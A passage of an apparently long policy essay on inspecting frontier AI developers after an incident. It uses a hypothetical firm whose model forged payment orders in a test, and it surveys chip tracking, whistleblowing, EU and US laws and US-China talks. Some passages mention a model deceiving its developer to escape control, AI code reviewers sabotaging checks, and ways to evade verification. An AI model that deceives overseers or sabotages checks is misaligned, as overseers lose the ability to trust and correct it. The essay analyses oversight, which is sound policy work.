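Shih and colleagues' idea of checkable claims is most useful when the two sides write the questions. "Is the model contained?" is a bad question because inspectors would have to prove that no copy exists anywhere. Harack and colleagues list this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of AI verification. A claim that is easier to check is "No complete copy of the weights left through these cables in March." If the weights take up a terabyte and the cables carried only 200 gigabytes out of the building that month, even a copy compressed to a quarter of its size would not have fitted. An employee could still have carried a copy out on a disk,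 so the inspectors would need a separate question about people.

Somebody also has to decide which claims matter. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified test score doesn't show whether the test measures the danger. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, developers of verification tools ask governments and companies to say which claims they most want to check, because some tools work for only one claim. They suggest, for example, checking that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed the agreed tests.

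### From choosing inspectors to handling a refusal

Scher imagines an international technical body staffed by people from certain member countries. Its auditors would work full-time inside the most important AI organisations, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978. Baker and colleagues focus more on limiting what any person sees. For Larkfield, foreign governments could approve a list of inspectors instead of sending their own. This would reduce the risk of spying, but it might not convince a government that suspected the US government of protecting an American company.

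Interviews can begin immediately. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee them to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. But if that government ordered the secret work, its official's presence could put pressure on the witness. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from this kind of pressure. At a private company with an independent regulator, the regulator could keep managers out of the room.

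The studies differ most over access. Scher and Thiergart are willing to allow human access while the technology matures, whereas Baker and colleagues aim for devices that would make it unnecessary. In his 2026 paper, Scher considers AI-assisted code review, which resembles the auditor in *Agentic Witnessing*, one of the best ways to monitor declared organisations. But inspectors would need to know that the review took place every time, and that the reviewing system was competent and wasn't sabotaging the check.

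The inspectors at Larkfield would therefore do well to interview the engineers, then read the test logs, and stop if those explain the forgery. Otherwise, they could read selected code on the premises without taking copies. They might then know something valuable to a rival, and today only contracts and laws would prevent them from passing it on.

Inspectors need a way to report uncertainty. Baker and colleagues treat ambiguous findings as a separate problem in designing an inspection system. If inspectors can answer only yes or no, they will be under pressure to guess when logs are incomplete. But "undetermined" can mean that the evidence never existed, that Larkfield lost it, or that Larkfield wouldn't show it. Inspectors should specify which in the public report, and they can do so without revealing any secrets.

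Baker and colleagues note that when a party refuses access, others could presume that it has broken the underlying rule, and the agreement could make the refusal a violation too. This discourages a developer from refusing just to hide something worse. The presumption would be harsh on a developer protecting a real trade secret, so it should apply only if the developer also rejects a less revealing way to answer the question, such as managed access.

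Scher would add search warrants for property, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge the host country has accepted. This goes well beyond anything governments have agreed on for AI. He models it on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which nobody has ever used.

### Looking for undeclared projects

Larkfield's cooperation would help little if a second team were running the same model in a rented building. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. They could be used for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, and running a finished model takes relatively few chips.

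Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments can track the chips from the factory. Developers are also learning to spread training over many smaller sites, which would make each site harder to notice. Tracking is much less useful for chips that buyers have already resold or smuggled.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* focuses on methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. Another method requires the owner to send back a particular chip at short notice. The paper rates both as likely to be highly effective for checking location,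 but neither would show what the chip had been used for.

The best tools for finding a wholly secret project are older ones, and Scher puts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies first. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For an employee in a dangerous country, asylum for the whole family might matter more than money.

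Whistleblowing works better against large projects. If each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 63 per cent for a team of 100 and about 18 per cent for a team of 20. Secret teams would be even smaller if AI systems did most of the research, and Scher expects that a project might eventually need little besides computing power. Whistleblowing, the method most ready for use today, could therefore become less useful as projects become more dangerous.

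### What governments can compel today

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it test a model if the documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it order a developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it.

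A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's turnover were €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The Act also comes close to inspection without disclosure. Article 78 requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary for their assessment, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator if they have an agreement that adequately protects it. But the person examining the code still sees it, so a dishonest expert could pass it on.

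Larkfield might escape all this because it hasn't released its model, and the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a concrete risk before anyone has been hurt, which would otherwise suit a capability revelation well.

Several US states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, except in a test designed to provoke this. The law also protects whistleblowers and exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

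California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans but lets them remove trade secrets. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This description resembles METR's redaction statements, except that the developer writes it.

New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on AI incidents, which adds outside audits. An audit could establish whether Larkfield had kept proper records before the leak, and such records would make a later inspection much easier. But an auditor who comes on a schedule may arrive months after the event.

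| | Time allowed for an incident report | Penalties | Would it cover Larkfield's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Probably not before release |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation | Probably not as an incident, because nobody was hurt |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Depends on whether a simulated forgery counts |

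Large developers in California must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If Larkfield thought its model could steal enough money to count as a catastrophe, the forgery might appear in one of these summaries. The state would then be relying on Larkfield's own account. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. California can sue a company over a false report, but its law doesn't give inspectors the right to enter the company's premises and look for one.

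The White House accord has no penalties. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The president called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It helped bring four outside teams into OpenAI in November, but a company that wanted to avoid inspection could leave the accord or never sign it.

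### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China announced official talks with the United States on AI after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington at first made no matching announcement. In September both governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to say.

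Experts interviewed by VOA gave different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government might notify the other when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Larkfield's forgery would meet neither, since it took place on a copy of the bank's system.

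Lowering the threshold too far would risk revealing capabilities to the other side. If Washington told Beijing that an unreleased American model could forge payment orders, the warning would give China's developers the same encouragement as the contractor's leak, with a government's authority behind it. An alert about an attack in progress is easier to justify because the other side needs it to protect itself. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. He also says both governments first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, because they can't share information they don't have.

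The dialogue was due to meet again by November. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must stay under human control.

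The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found no mention of this in any written statement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but none of its four points, as listed in Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), is about AI.

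By late November the talks had led to a channel and a spoken promise, but apparently no threshold for an alert and no inspections. Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That might be an easier subject than inspection, since each government could enforce the rules on its own companies.

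### Proposals for an international body

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister published a call for control of the most advanced AI models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders back it, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents.

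The call's most ambitious proposal is for UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold. Such an institution would suit Larkfield's case better than a system that acts only after damage occurs. It resembles the technical body in the draft treaty that Scher uses, but more countries might accept it because the call doesn't require a halt to AI development.

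The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged binding measures. Their call is not itself binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Without the United States and China, an inspectorate would have no right to enter most of the companies it would particularly want to inspect.

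Even before it had the right to inspect, an institution could agree on what counts as an incident, train inspectors, and organise practice inspections at companies that volunteered. Britain and Norway spent years rehearsing warhead inspections, though no treaty required them. A rehearsal at an AI company would be cheaper, and the company could use an old model whose secrets no longer mattered much.

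### Is any of this realistic?

Sceptics about feasibility can cite the designers' own work. Baker and colleagues say cheats will probably be able to get around the chip-based and external devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scher writes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban on research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which condenses Scher and Thiergart's study, says testing methods might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development. That is plausible, but the agreement would then have to come before the tools meant to make it trustworthy.

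Inspecting AI after an incident requires less than verifying a treaty. Interviews, logs and a preserved copy of the model could probably show whether Larkfield's model had a signing key, just as METR's investigation settled several questions about the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors wouldn't need to find every chip in China. The technical objections matter much more to the wider claim that nobody anywhere is secretly copying Larkfield.

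A harder argument to answer is that neither the United States nor China has much incentive to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. The United States is ahead in AI, and China is close enough to think it can catch up. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reports.

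Baker and colleagues see a commercial reason to cooperate. The United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries partly because it can't tell what buyers will do with the chips. If buyers could prove they were using them for permitted work, American companies could sell more, and the government could replace some broad bans with narrower rules. This might interest Chinese cloud companies too, although Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it can get under licence.

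A country may also sign an agreement that its own officials can't or won't enforce. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of one proposed AI treaty, argues that Chinese regulators can lack the independence and power to enforce even national law. The paper offers civil nuclear power as a partial answer to this problem. IAEA inspectors work in China alongside two national bodies that answer to Party-led ministries, and this arrangement has provided technical checks without real independence. But a government might itself want to hide an AI laboratory's most valuable work, whereas a reactor's owner gains little by hiding the reactor from the government.

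Inspectors' powers could also do harm. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting monitoring to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Those limits would protect a university laboratory, and would also leave the eight-chip experiments unmonitored. Post-incident inspection can avoid much of the risk of misuse if the inspectors' powers end once they have answered the agreed questions.

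Political will can change quickly after a shock. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, after which even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated. Within ten months, the two countries had set up a hotline and agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They could agree on the ban that quickly partly because they had spent years learning to detect each other's tests. If an AI crisis came next year, governments could use interviews, records and spies, but they would have no proven way to let a rival's inspectors check secret code without seeing it.
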